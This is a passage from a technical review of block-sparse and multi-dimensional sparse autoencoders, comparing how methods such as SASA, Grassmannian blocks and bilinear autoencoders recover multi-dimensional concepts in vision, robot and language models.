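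None of the three variants applies ReLU to the coordinates, so they can be negative. A block of two atoms can therefore represent a circle around the origin, for which a standard SAE needs at least three latents. The disadvantage is that such a block has the same norm for opposite points, so it can respond to two unrelated concepts that happen to point in opposite directions.

### Recovering known shapes

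To test whether blocks recover individual concepts, Fel and colleagues built data from 128 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. The shapes need about 237 directions in total, so they have to overlap. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes, with no noise.

For each shape, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence, then measured how much of the shape's contribution that block alone explained. For the TopK SAE, they used the n best-fitting atoms, where n is the dimension of the shape's subspace. The oracle in the table is given which shapes are present and which subspaces they occupy.

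| Method | Variance explained | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | – |
| Three block methods | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The TopK SAE was the vanilla variant with one latent per block, so its latents could also be negative. Two of its atoms could have represented a circle together, but training didn't produce such a pair.

SMixAE (Francel, 2026) also gives each unit several dimensions. Its encoder uses a version of ReLU that reduces negative values, and it selects units across a batch of inputs. Recovery rose to 0.85 after Fel and colleagues removed the ReLU and selected the units with the largest norms separately for each input. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

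MFA, short for mixture of factor analyzers, has a more basic mismatch with this data. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use it to divide a language model's activation space into regions that each vary mainly in a few directions. The model assumes that an activation comes from a single region $c$:

$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the region's centre, and the columns of $W_c$ are its main directions. If several regions could have produced an activation, MFA averages their reconstructions, with weights that sum to 1. These weights represent uncertainty about which region produced the activation, not how many concepts are present. When several concepts are present, the average falls short of their sum, as it does with SpaDE.

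Fel and colleagues repaired MFA by keeping its learned subspaces and fitting several of them jointly to each activation. MFA had therefore learned useful subspaces but combined them incorrectly. Fel and colleagues treat the repaired version as a heuristic because it contradicts MFA's assumption that each activation belongs to one region.

The test's design favours block methods, because the data follow the additive model from which Fel and colleagues derived those methods. MFA might do better on data in which each activation belongs to one region. The researchers also report each method's results at the best of many settings, but with real activations they would have no known shapes to guide that choice.

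### Concepts that occupy two blocks

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) found lower recovery in a separate test on similar data. It trained the Grassmannian variant with 256 blocks of three latents, keeping four active. A single block explained 77% of a shape's variance on average, compared with 36% for the atoms of an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's atoms after training raised its score to as much as 65%. When some shapes tended to occur together, which can make grouping after training less accurate, the grouped SAE fell to 59% at best, while the block method stayed at 77%.

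But some shapes still split between two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries from different starting points, and every shape fitted into one block in at least one of them. Changing the number of blocks from 128 to 512 didn't prevent the splits, and raising the number of active blocks from four to eight made every shape split. In a real model, nobody knows how many concepts an activation contains, and the number probably varies, so a fixed number of active blocks will often be too high.

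The splits seem to start early in training. Two blocks begin to learn the same shape at about the same time and become more alike, then move apart until they cover nearly perpendicular parts of it. Each block explains something the other misses, so removing either would increase the error. This differs from tiling by an SAE, where each latent covers a region of the shape.

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, considers the blocks in order of their norms and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Two blocks that represent the same shape now compete for it, and their overlap grows as each learns the whole shape. Once the overlap passes a second threshold, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. On the data with coinciding shapes, this raised the share of well-recovered curved shapes from 77% to 90%. The method could wrongly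 skip blocks in real models, where different concepts may have overlapping subspaces and still occur together.

Human labels can also keep a concept in one block. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used images with outlined objects to train blocks on DINOv3. They initialized one block per object category with the main directions in that category's image patches. Later, they added losses that reward a chosen block for responding to the object and reconstructing how the object differs from the background.

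A language model reviewed the blocks blind and gave them an average coherence score of 93.4%, which means that the image regions a block responds to most strongly usually share a specific meaning. A control with the same object losses but without the special starting directions scored 67.9%. The full method also adjusts the loss weights during training, but the authors say this contributes less, so the starting directions probably matter most. That would fit Jerpelea and Ananthram's finding that splits form early.

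The benefit extended to object categories whose labels the researchers had left out. One block per category detected 66.1% of the image crops that contained the object, compared with 59.2% for the control, at similar false-positive rates. This guidance still requires a list of categories, so it can't replace an open-ended search for concepts.

### Blocks in real models

In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for the block that best detected each ImageNet class. Blocks had higher F1 scores than single latents, and the gap widened with block size. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which used labelled images to fit the best direction inside a block for each class. A single latent has only one direction, and larger blocks offer more to choose from.

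When 64 units were active, maps of where a concept is active in an image were also about five times smoother with four latents per block than with one. We would expect this if an SAE divides a surface between several latents while one block covers all of it.

The researchers also found a block whose norm rises and falls with the amount of light on an object. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, and the relationship held at every height of the sun. The block was active for all twelve models, so it doesn't depend on the object's identity. However, the amount of light is a single quantity, so the value of one latent could follow it too. The researchers didn't run the same test on an SAE.

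Blocks don't always contain a whole concept in real models either. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained them on DINOv3 and the image model CLIP and found that most concepts were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a concept.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks of three latents with an SAE on MolmoAct2, a robot model that turns camera images, instructions and the robot's state into movements. Both dictionaries allowed 63 active coordinates, as 21 blocks or 63 single latents. In 60 trials, the researchers edited the activation at the noun in the instruction to make the robot pick up a different object. The robot completed the task with that object in 93.3% of trials using blocks and 75.0% using SAE latents.

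Blocks did worse than latents when the researchers changed where the model perceived the objects. In new situations, the block edits reproduced 84.6% of the effect of replacing the full activation, compared with 97.3% for the latent edits. The edits used fewer blocks than latents on average (20.4 versus 36.3), but counting units understates the size of the block edits, since 20.4 blocks contain about 61 coordinates.

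It is less clear whether blocks suit language. Fel and colleagues tested them only on vision and image-generation models, and they suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for text and video. They cite work on temporal structure by Lubana and colleagues, which found that context determines much of an activation. A block selects concepts separately for each token, so, like a standard SAE, it doesn't capture this structure.

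### Choosing the block size by counting bits

Reconstruction error can't determine the best block size, because the error keeps falling as blocks get larger. Fel and colleagues therefore compare dictionaries by *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{coordinates}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{1}{N}L_{\text{dictionary}}$$

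The first term is the information needed to identify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The second is the information needed to specify their coordinates, and the third is the information needed to describe whatever the blocks leave unexplained, down to the permitted error. The last term is the information needed to specify the dictionary itself, divided among the $N$ activations it describes.

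Naming blocks takes far fewer bits than naming the same number of atoms separately. With four blocks of two atoms each, there are four ways to choose one block, which takes 2 bits, but 28 ways to choose any two of the eight atoms, which takes 4.8 bits. The difference grows with the dictionary. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks with four atoms each takes about 164 bits, while choosing 64 of the 32,768 atoms takes about 664 bits. Either way, the code must also include 64 coordinates.

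This calculation exaggerates the advantage if an SAE's latents follow regular patterns, because it assigns bits as if every combination of atoms were equally likely. If four latents were always active together, a better code could represent them as a group and save most of the extra bits.

Each additional coordinate in a block takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+v/\delta)$ bits whenever the block is active, where $v$ is the coordinate's variance and $\delta$ is the permitted error per direction. For example, a coordinate whose variance is 15 times the permitted error takes about 2 bits. Adding a direction shortens the description only if it saves more bits in the residual than the extra coordinate and the larger dictionary add.

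Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, with 1 to 32 latents per block, and mainly compared them at a permitted error of 20% of the variance. With the Grassmannian variant, descriptions were shortest with two to four latents per block, and blocks gave shorter descriptions than single latents in every setting they compared. In these comparisons, the numbers of units and active units stay the same as the blocks grow, so the length needed to name the active units is constant. The best block size therefore depends on the other three terms in the description length.

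The vanilla variant gives weaker support for blocks. Its best block size ranged from one to three latents, depending on the setting, so single latents were sometimes best. The group lasso variant tolerated larger blocks but left more unexplained. Fel and colleagues caution that the minima are shallow and that they tested only nine block sizes, so they rely on the general direction of the effect rather than an exact number.

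The best block size also shrank as the dictionary grew wider, probably because a wide dictionary can cover one concept with several small blocks. A concept's subspace dimension can't depend on the dictionary's width, so the best block size is a good compromise for compressing the whole dataset rather than a measure of any one concept's dimension. At that size, a six-dimensional concept may still be split across several blocks.

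### How many directions does a block use?

A block doesn't have to use all its latents. To see how many it uses, Fel and colleagues computed the stable rank of each block's coordinates, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. The average levelled off near three, even in blocks with 16 latents. They conclude from this that DINOv3's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

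The paper's appendix also reports the *effective rank*, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, which gives a very different number. Like the participation ratio, it equals $D$ if $D$ directions have equal variance, but it gives weak directions more influence. For blocks with 16 latents, the effective rank was 60 to 66% of the maximum in the vanilla and Grassmannian variants, or about ten directions. In the group lasso variant it was 17%, or fewer than three.

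The two measures can disagree this much even when both are calculated correctly. For example, a block with variance 1 in one direction and 0.133 in each of the other fifteen has a stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of 11.5. Whether such a block has three dimensions or more than eleven depends on whether the weaker directions matter to the network's computation, which neither rank measures.

An average of three directions could mean that every block uses three, or that half use one and half use five. Fel and colleagues describe a "spectrum" of dimensions but report only averages, in the appendices as well as the main text, so their results don't show how much the blocks differ. That variation matters most for deciding whether concepts need blocks of different sizes. The average also isn't near three for every model, since the study of robot models found an average stable rank of about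 5.3 for blocks with 16 latents.

### The curve manifold

A block that represents curve orientation in the image classifier InceptionV1 shows why the stable rank isn't a count of dimensions. Earlier research had found neurons in this network that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and SAE latents divide the orientations more finely. Fel and colleagues trained blocks with 16 latents and found one block that was active for every orientation. Its coordinates trace a closed loop as the curve turns, so the separate detectors appear to respond to different values of one continuous concept.

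The first four Fourier modes of this loop carry 58.9, 18.3, 12.0 and 7.2% of its variance. Suppose each mode divides its variance equally between its two directions. The strongest direction then has 29.5% of the total, and the stable rank is

$$\frac{1}{0.295} \approx 3.4$$

This is close to the average for DINOv3. But it takes six directions to explain 89% of the variance and eight to explain 96%, even though the manifold is one-dimensional. A concept with a stable rank of about three can therefore need twice as many atoms.

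The additional directions are useful. The second mode repeats every 180 degrees, so it represents a curve's orientation but not which of the two opposite ways the curve faces. The responses of some families of curve detectors in InceptionV1 also repeat every 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues suggest that these detectors use the second mode.

The block also makes the concept look lower-dimensional than it is in the network. In InceptionV1's raw response to the same curves, the first mode carries only 43.6% of the variance, and the second and third carry 25.9% and 16.8%. Under the same assumption about equal directions, the stable rank is about 4.6. The block preserves the strongest mode better than the others, so measuring a concept through a trained block can underestimate its dimension.

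### One size for every concept

With only three latents, the curve block could have held at most 68% of the recovered loop's variance, and other blocks would have had to represent the rest. A one-dimensional concept needs only one of a block's three latents, which leaves room for two more concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram observed blocks that each contained up to three one-dimensional concepts. A shared block size therefore limits every concept to the same capacity, regardless of how much it needs.

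One experiment mixed blocks of different sizes in a single dictionary. It had 128 blocks with one latent, 38 with two and 90 with three, for data made from 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes. The hope was that training would assign each shape to a block of the right size, but it didn't.

Selecting blocks by norm favored the larger ones too much, as expected, since an activation unrelated to either block has, on average, three times the squared norm in a three-latent block that it has in a single latent. Dividing each norm by $\sqrt b$, where $b$ is the number of latents in the block, corrects for this but favored smaller blocks too much. A point of length 1 that lies entirely inside a three-latent block then scores only 0.58, so a single latent with a cosine of 0.6 to that point would score higher than the block that represents it perfectly. Applying a fixed penalty per latent and replacing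 TopK with JumpReLU also failed.

Training did not find the correct assignment, even though Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that it would have a lower loss than a dictionary with equal blocks. Shapes settle into blocks during the first passes over the data, and moving one to a better block would increase the loss for a long time before reducing it.

### Quadratic latents

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, build multi-dimensional units in a way that doesn't fix their size in advance. Each latent of a *bilinear autoencoder* multiplies two weighted sums of the activation's entries:

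$$f_j(x) = (l_j\cdot x)(r_j\cdot x)$$

If both directions are the same, the latent is the squared component of $x$ along that direction. Adding two such latents with perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ gives

$$(u\cdot x)^2 + (v\cdot x)^2$$

which is the squared length of the activation's projection onto a plane. The Grassmannian variant selects its blocks by the same quantity, apart from a constant factor. Adding a third latent would extend the plane to a three-dimensional subspace. Combinations with other weights can describe other shapes, such as cones.

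The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of an activation's entries instead of the entries themselves. An activation with 768 entries has 589,824 such products, but Dooms and Gauderis rewrite the error so that they never compute the full list. Because every latent is a quadratic function, they can work out from the weights alone what a combination of latents responds to.

They used the weights to extract several subspaces from a language model. The first digits of years form an off-centre circle in one, and different uses of "new" form a triangle in another. A third, for words such as "because" that introduce a subordinate clause, seems to contain only straight directions. The method can therefore represent simple and curved concepts with the same kind of latent.

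A quadratic latent has the same value for $x$ and $-x$, so it can't distinguish opposite activations. The number of independent directions in a combination of latents is easy to compute, but it depends on which latents we combine. Adding a latent from an unrelated concept increases the number just as adding a missing direction of the same concept does.

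## Can each unit learn its own dimension?

Blocks of equal size give every concept the same capacity, but a block doesn't have to use all of it. Dalili and Mahdavi propose Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA), which penalise each block for the directions it uses, so a block for a simple concept should use fewer. In synthetic data, blocks for simpler concepts did use fewer directions, but the numbers were far from matching the concepts' dimensions. Blocks for one-dimensional concepts still used about four directions.

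### How SASA works

SASA encodes and decodes almost exactly like the vanilla block autoencoder that Fel and colleagues tested on vision models. Every block has $r$ latents, with coordinates $z_k = E_k x$ for an activation $x$. The $s$ blocks with the largest norms stay active, and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = \sum_k D_k z_k$. The difference is in the training loss. An active block contributes $W_k x$ to the reconstruction, where $W_k = D_k E_k$ is its *reconstruction map*, and SASA minimises

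$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_k \lVert W_k\rVert_*$$

The *nuclear norm* $\lVert W_k\rVert_*$ is the sum of the map's singular values. A block that rebuilds three perpendicular directions exactly and ignores all others has three singular values of 1, so its nuclear norm is 3. The penalty applies to the product of encoder and decoder, so shrinking the atoms while enlarging the coordinates doesn't reduce it. Rotating the coordinates inside a block doesn't change it either.

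### Which directions the penalty removes

Suppose one block handles one concept and nothing else. Let $m_j$ be the average squared size of the concept's component along direction $j$, taken over all inputs and counting as zero wherever the concept is absent. The singular value that minimises the loss is then

$$w_j = \max\!\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2m_j},\; 0\right)$$

The block drops every direction with $m_j$ below $\lambda/2$ and shrinks the others, the weakest ones most.

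The earlier curve spans six directions, with variances of 0.30, 0.125 and 0.075 in two directions each. If the curve is present in every input, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps all six directions, 0.2 keeps four and 0.3 keeps two.

The number of directions a block keeps also depends on how often its concept occurs. If the same concept occurs in only half of the inputs, every $m_j$ halves, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ the block keeps two directions instead of four. If it occurs in a third of the inputs, the block keeps none. With one penalty for the whole dictionary, a rare concept gets fewer directions than a common concept with the same shape.

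### One concept, one block

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's loss favours keeping a single concept in one block. They assume that the activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace, that only one block can be active, that each block has at least $d$ latents, and that $\lambda$ is positive but less than $t^2/d$. Every solution with the lowest possible loss then uses the same block for all activations, and that block's map is

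$$W = \left(1-\frac{\lambda d}{2t^2}\right)P$$

where $P$ projects onto the concept's subspace. The map has exactly $d$ nonzero singular values, so in this case the block learns the correct dimension, even if it has latents to spare.

Splitting increases the total loss because the penalty counts each block's directions once, however few activations the block handles. For a circle of radius 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, a single block has two singular values of 0.9, which gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. If one block instead handles the points closer to the horizontal axis and another handles those closer to the vertical axis, each still needs two directions to reconstruct its points well, and the lowest possible total rises to 0.33. An L1 penalty has the opposite effect, as discussed above.

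The theorem describes the best solution but doesn't guarantee that training finds it. Its result also depends on the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, one block and two blocks can both rebuild the circle without error, so both can reach the same loss.

### Why the proof stops at one concept

When an activation contains several concepts, SASA must also select the right blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi refer to results from signal processing, which show that an algorithm can identify the $s$ active subspaces if

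$$s < \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest cosine between a direction in one concept's subspace and a direction in another's. These results assume the subspaces are known, so they don't show that training will learn them.

The condition is also strict. With ten active blocks, $\mu$ must be below 0.053. In a SASA dictionary for GPT-2 with that many active blocks, the median overlap between pairs of the 500 most active blocks was 0.131, about what two random five-dimensional subspaces would have in a 768-dimensional space. If the learned blocks resemble the model's real concepts, a typical pair of concepts overlaps too much to meet the condition.

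The loss also doesn't favour separate blocks for separate concepts. Suppose two one-dimensional concepts have perpendicular directions and occur independently. Two blocks with one direction apiece have the same total nuclear norm as one block with both directions, and both arrangements can have the same error. But when both concepts are present, the shared block takes up only one of the $s$ active places, so sharing lowers the loss if places are scarce. A block with two directions may therefore represent one two-dimensional concept or two unrelated ones.

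### Does a block's rank follow the concept's dimension?

The direct test used synthetic activations, each the sum of eight concepts drawn from a set of 128. The concepts had between one and eight dimensions. The dictionary had 128 blocks, enough for one per concept, and activated eight per input. Each block had ten latents, more than any concept needed. Dalili and Mahdavi ran the same training with and without the penalty and matched the blocks to the known concepts. They defined a block's effective rank as the smallest number of singular values of $W_k$ whose squares make up at least 90% of the total.

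| Penalty coefficient | Rank, one-dimensional concepts | Rank, eight-dimensional concepts | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| 300 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, a block's rank barely reflects the dimension of its concept. The two kinds of block differ in rank by only 1.0, although their concepts differ by seven dimensions. With the penalty, they differ by 3.7. The penalty mainly removes unneeded directions, and it lowers explained variance by about one percentage point. Even with the penalty, the rank differs from the dimension by a factor of four for the simplest concepts.

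A block with a rank of four may have one strong direction and nine weak ones. If the weak directions have equal singular values, each is about 13% of the largest, compared with about 20% for a rank of seven. The stable rank of the map would then be only 1.2 with the penalty and 1.4 without it, so the block would be close to one-dimensional either way. Alternatively, the block may have several strong directions, some of which represent parts of other concepts. An average rank can't distinguish these two possibilities, but the singular values of individual blocks would.

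The comparison includes only blocks that cover at least half of their matched concept's subspace, which leaves out the worst failures. It also tests only one positive coefficient, 300. The GPT-2 experiments used 0.5, but we can't compare the two directly because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the activations. The rank test uses only synthetic data, where the true dimensions are known, so it's unclear how closely the ranks of SASA's blocks follow the dimensions of GPT-2's concepts.

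### The width is still a ceiling

The penalty can only remove directions, so a concept with more than $r$ dimensions needs several blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA on the synthetic data described earlier, in which each activation is the sum of four concepts with up to 16 dimensions. They allowed four active blocks and switched off the penalty. With 16 latents per block, the blocks explained 95.6% of the variance of 16-dimensional concepts. With eight latents per block, each of these concepts took about two blocks, and the explained variance fell to 83.0%. It also fell for one-dimensional concepts, from 97.8% to 91.6%, probably because larger concepts used up some of the four active blocks.

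With the same number of active latents, the TopK SAE described earlier reached only 47.1% for 16-dimensional concepts, so blocks help even when they are too narrow. Blocks also help without the nuclear-norm penalty, which suggests that selecting latents together accounts for much of SASA's advantage here.

The reported number of blocks per concept is less informative, because it wouldn't show the kind of splitting that the theorem rules out. It is the number of blocks needed to span 90% of the concept's subspace. If two blocks each spanned the whole subspace and divided the activations between them, the number would still be one, since either block would be enough.

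### Measuring absorption in GPT-2

In the main language-model comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 small with 4,096 blocks of six latents each and 20 blocks active on each token. The TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also had 24,576 latents in total and 120 active per token. They trained each method on 300 million tokens, with three random initializations.

The comparison focuses on feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. The standard test, from Chanin and colleagues, uses the first letters of words:

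1. Train a probe on GPT-2's activations to find the direction for, say, "begins with S".
2. Find the few latents that best predict the letter. These are the main latents.
3. For words that begin with S, measure how much of the activation's component along the probe's direction comes from other latents when the main ones supply too little.

*Mean absorption* is the average share of the component that other latents supply. *Full absorption* is the fraction of words on which every main latent is inactive and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the component.

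The researchers added a second test with ten families of related terms, each with 4 to 16 members. The probe detects the family, and a unit is either one SAE latent or one whole SASA block. The table gives the mean absorption percentage for three active counts, and lower is better.

| Method | Letters, 60 | Letters, 120 | Letters, 240 | Families, 60 | Families, 120 | Families, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
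| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| SASA | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

SASA does much better on families, especially at low active counts. The letter results are mixed. BatchTopK is better at an active count of 60. At 120, SASA has a large lead in the main comparison but loses to TopK at the other two dictionary sizes. With half as many latents, TopK scores 13.8% and SASA 15.1%, and with twice as many, TopK scores 13.2% and SASA 16.6% (lower is better).

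SASA has less full absorption of letters than the baselines at all three sizes when 120 latents are active. This is partly because all six coordinates of an active block are normally nonzero, so a main latent counts as inactive only if SASA drops its entire block. In an ordinary SAE, each latent can be inactive by itself.

The family test also favours blocks in another way. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each day of the week. The test adds main latents only while each one clearly improves the prediction, so it may stop before it has included all seven, and the remaining days can then count as absorbed. A block that contains the whole week avoids this problem because it is a single unit. Scoring sets of six SAE latents, grouped after training, would make the comparison fairer. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that such grouping recovered much of the advantage of blocks in their synthetic data.

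### Which member of the family?

A block that detects weekdays is more useful if its coordinates also show which day it is. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore trained classifiers to predict which member of a family, such as which weekday, was present from either one SASA block or up to six SAE latents. SASA's accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best baseline. Accuracy rose to 94.8% for SASA with four blocks and to 86.7% for BatchTopK with 24 latents.

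Here both methods may use the same number of latents, which answers one objection to the family test. But a unit was eligible only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. If all seven days of the week are equally common, a latent for Tuesday is active on a seventh of the examples, so the rule excludes it. Six such latents would identify all seven days, since the seventh is the day on which none of them is active. The result shows that SASA's general units contain more detail than an SAE's general latents, but not that the SAE as a whole contains less information about the members.

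### What the blocks cost

SASA rebuilds activations less accurately than the three baselines. Replacing GPT-2's activations with SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, on a scale where setting the activations to zero gives 0% and leaving them unchanged gives 100%. The baselines preserved between 99.6% and 99.7%, so SASA lost three to four times as much.

Comparing SASA with an SAE at equal active counts favors the SAE. Choosing 20 of 4,096 blocks takes about 180 bits, while choosing 120 of 24,576 latents takes about 1,090. An SAE can select any combination of latents, including those that SASA's fixed groups rule out, so we would expect it to have a lower error. A comparison at equal description length, like the one Fel and colleagues made for vision, would show whether blocks represent GPT-2's activations more efficiently.

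Blocks may also be slightly harder to describe. In an automated test, a language model describes when a unit is active and then predicts its activity from that description. In an earlier version of the paper, SASA scored 0.833 on this test and BatchTopK scored 0.840. That version also reported a mean letter absorption of 4.6% for SASA. In the newer experiments, absorption for SASA with blocks of six is never below 10%, so these measurements seem to depend heavily on details of training or scoring.

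The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained without a warm-up phase or input normalisation. In addition, all of these results come from the researchers who designed SASA.

### Does SASA need less training data?

Dalili and Mahdavi argue that SASA should need fewer activations to learn a concept than an SAE that splits it. The SAE needs enough activations to train every fragment, and the number of fragments can grow exponentially with the concept's dimension. The number of activations needed to estimate the subspace directly grows only with the square of the dimension.

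The proof doesn't show that the method needs fewer examples than an SAE to learn low-dimensional concepts. It guarantees recovery of a two-dimensional concept in GPT-2 to within 10% of its length, with 95% confidence, given about 530,000 examples. An SAE could cover the same circle with 16 signed atoms, and the paper's lower bound for training them all is about 90 examples. Because 530,000 is a sufficient number and 90 is only a minimum, comparing them doesn't show which method learns faster. The argument is more persuasive for concepts with many dimensions.

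On the language model Mistral 7B, SASA was trained on half as many tokens as a published SAE (500 million instead of one billion) and had half as many latents, with 80 active instead of 285. It still explained more of the variance, 98.6% compared with 96.7%. But the published SAE uses an L1 penalty, which shrinks latent values, so comparing SASA with a TopK SAE with the same budget would be a better test of whether blocks help.

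### Steering months and weekdays

In the Mistral experiments, Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether blocks affect the model's output. They used a layer 8 dictionary with 4,096 blocks of eight latents, and chose the block that best detected month names and the one that best detected weekday names. Each prompt gives a sentence and then repeats it up to the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on".

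In the first experiment, they replaced the name in the first sentence with an unrelated noun such as "lamp". They then took the block's average contribution at month or weekday names, doubled it, and added it to the activation at the noun. The table shows the total probability of all month names or all weekday names as the next word.

| Vector added | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 5.0% |
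| From the selected block | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| From the next-best block for the same concept | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| From the block for the other concept | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Random direction | 5.9% | 5.9% |

All the vectors for a concept had the same length, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect. The block's vector also worked in sentences where the concept didn't fit. For example, adding the month vector to prompts that called for a weekday raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8%.

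This is good evidence that the selected blocks are specific to their concepts, but it does little to show whether they need several directions. The added vector is a single direction, and the controls don't include the atom of a standard SAE latent, which might work equally well. The experiment also measures only whether the model names any month. Moving from the coordinates for March to those for July and checking the answer would test whether the block's coordinates determine which month it names.

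The second experiment kept the name in the sentence and removed the block's eight-dimensional subspace from the activation. The probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, and that of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing other blocks, removing random subspaces, and subtracting a random vector of the same length all had almost no effect. Without a name in the prompt, the probabilities would be about 5%, so removing the block eliminated only a little over half of the name's effect. The rest probably comes from directions outside the block, or from information that earlier layers had copied to other tokens.

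### Six latents or two?

If the penalty adapted each block's dimension well, making blocks wider than necessary would do little harm. Dalili and Mahdavi varied the block width in a GPT-2 dictionary with 12,288 latents, keeping the number of active latents fixed. With 30 active latents, for example, SASA can use five blocks of six or 15 blocks of two.

| | Five blocks of six | 15 blocks of two |
|---|---|---|
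| Mean letter absorption | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| Mean family absorption | 7.9% | 19.3% |
| Predictive performance preserved | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy in predicting members | 69.7% | 62.7% |

No single block width suits everything, since narrow blocks are better for letters and reconstruction and wide blocks are better for families. The advantage of narrow blocks on letters disappears at an active count of 60, where the two widths score 15.9% and 15.4%. This suggests that wide blocks hurt mainly because they leave too few active places.

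The penalty doesn't solve this problem, because shrinking a block to one direction doesn't free capacity for other concepts. The block still takes up one of the $s$ places, and SASA doesn't reassign the five unused latents.

Wide blocks can also combine neighbouring concepts. In the earlier GPT-2 experiments, one block of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons. Dalili and Mahdavi compare it with the 35 atoms that Engels and colleagues found in three separate clusters for days, months and years. But GPT-2's raw activations for temporal terms need 14 principal components to explain 90% of their variance, so six directions can't capture that much. Using fewer units is not better in every respect if a single unit merges several concepts and omits part of each.

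A plot of the same block shows the months in a circle, but the researchers fitted the projection to put them in calendar order. With 12 months and six coordinates, such a fit would explain about 55% of the variance even if the months were arranged at random.

### Other ways to choose the size

A dictionary can instead mix several fixed block sizes, but this failed in Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiment. SASA does not need to compare blocks of different widths, but it still selects blocks using a norm, and a block with more strong directions collects more interference from unrelated concepts.

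Researchers could merge single latents into blocks by training an ordinary SAE, grouping related atoms, and replacing each group with a block of the dimension that PCA suggests. For groups of atoms in existing SAEs, Dalili and Mahdavi compared the number of atoms with the number of directions needed to explain 80% of the variance. The median ratio of atoms to directions was 1.67 for Mistral and 2.18 for GPT-2. A basis with a positive and a negative atom along each axis would give a ratio of two, so a typical group may contain little redundancy for merging to remove.

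*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a way to find groups of latents without choosing the groups' size. If a model's latents lie in perpendicular subspaces, a singular value decomposition of the encoder's weights separates the latents by subspace, because each singular vector involves latents from only one subspace. The method revealed two large groups, one of which had larger weights and responded to fewer distinct tokens. It doesn't suit thousands of small concepts in superposition, because their subspaces can't all be perpendicular.

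Pruning would start from a trained SASA dictionary and delete the weak directions in each block. If the leftover directions in the rank test really have 13% of the main direction's strength, a cutoff of 50% would reduce those blocks to one dimension. To use the freed capacity, the autoencoder would then need a limit on active directions instead of active blocks, so that six one-dimensional concepts could be active in place of one six-dimensional concept. Further training with this limit would show whether that capacity goes to concepts the first dictionary missed.

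Some of the concepts SASA groups together may not need larger units. Peng and colleagues predict that when a general concept disappears from an SAE because its latent splits into specific ones, it should return in a much wider SAE with a suitable number of active latents. They tested this on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species in two text-embedding models. Recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, and some general concepts disappeared at intermediate widths before returning. The GPT-2 comparison stops at 49,152 latents, and TopK's family absorption does not clearly improve up to that width. Training both methods at greater widths would show whether single latents for the families eventually appear.
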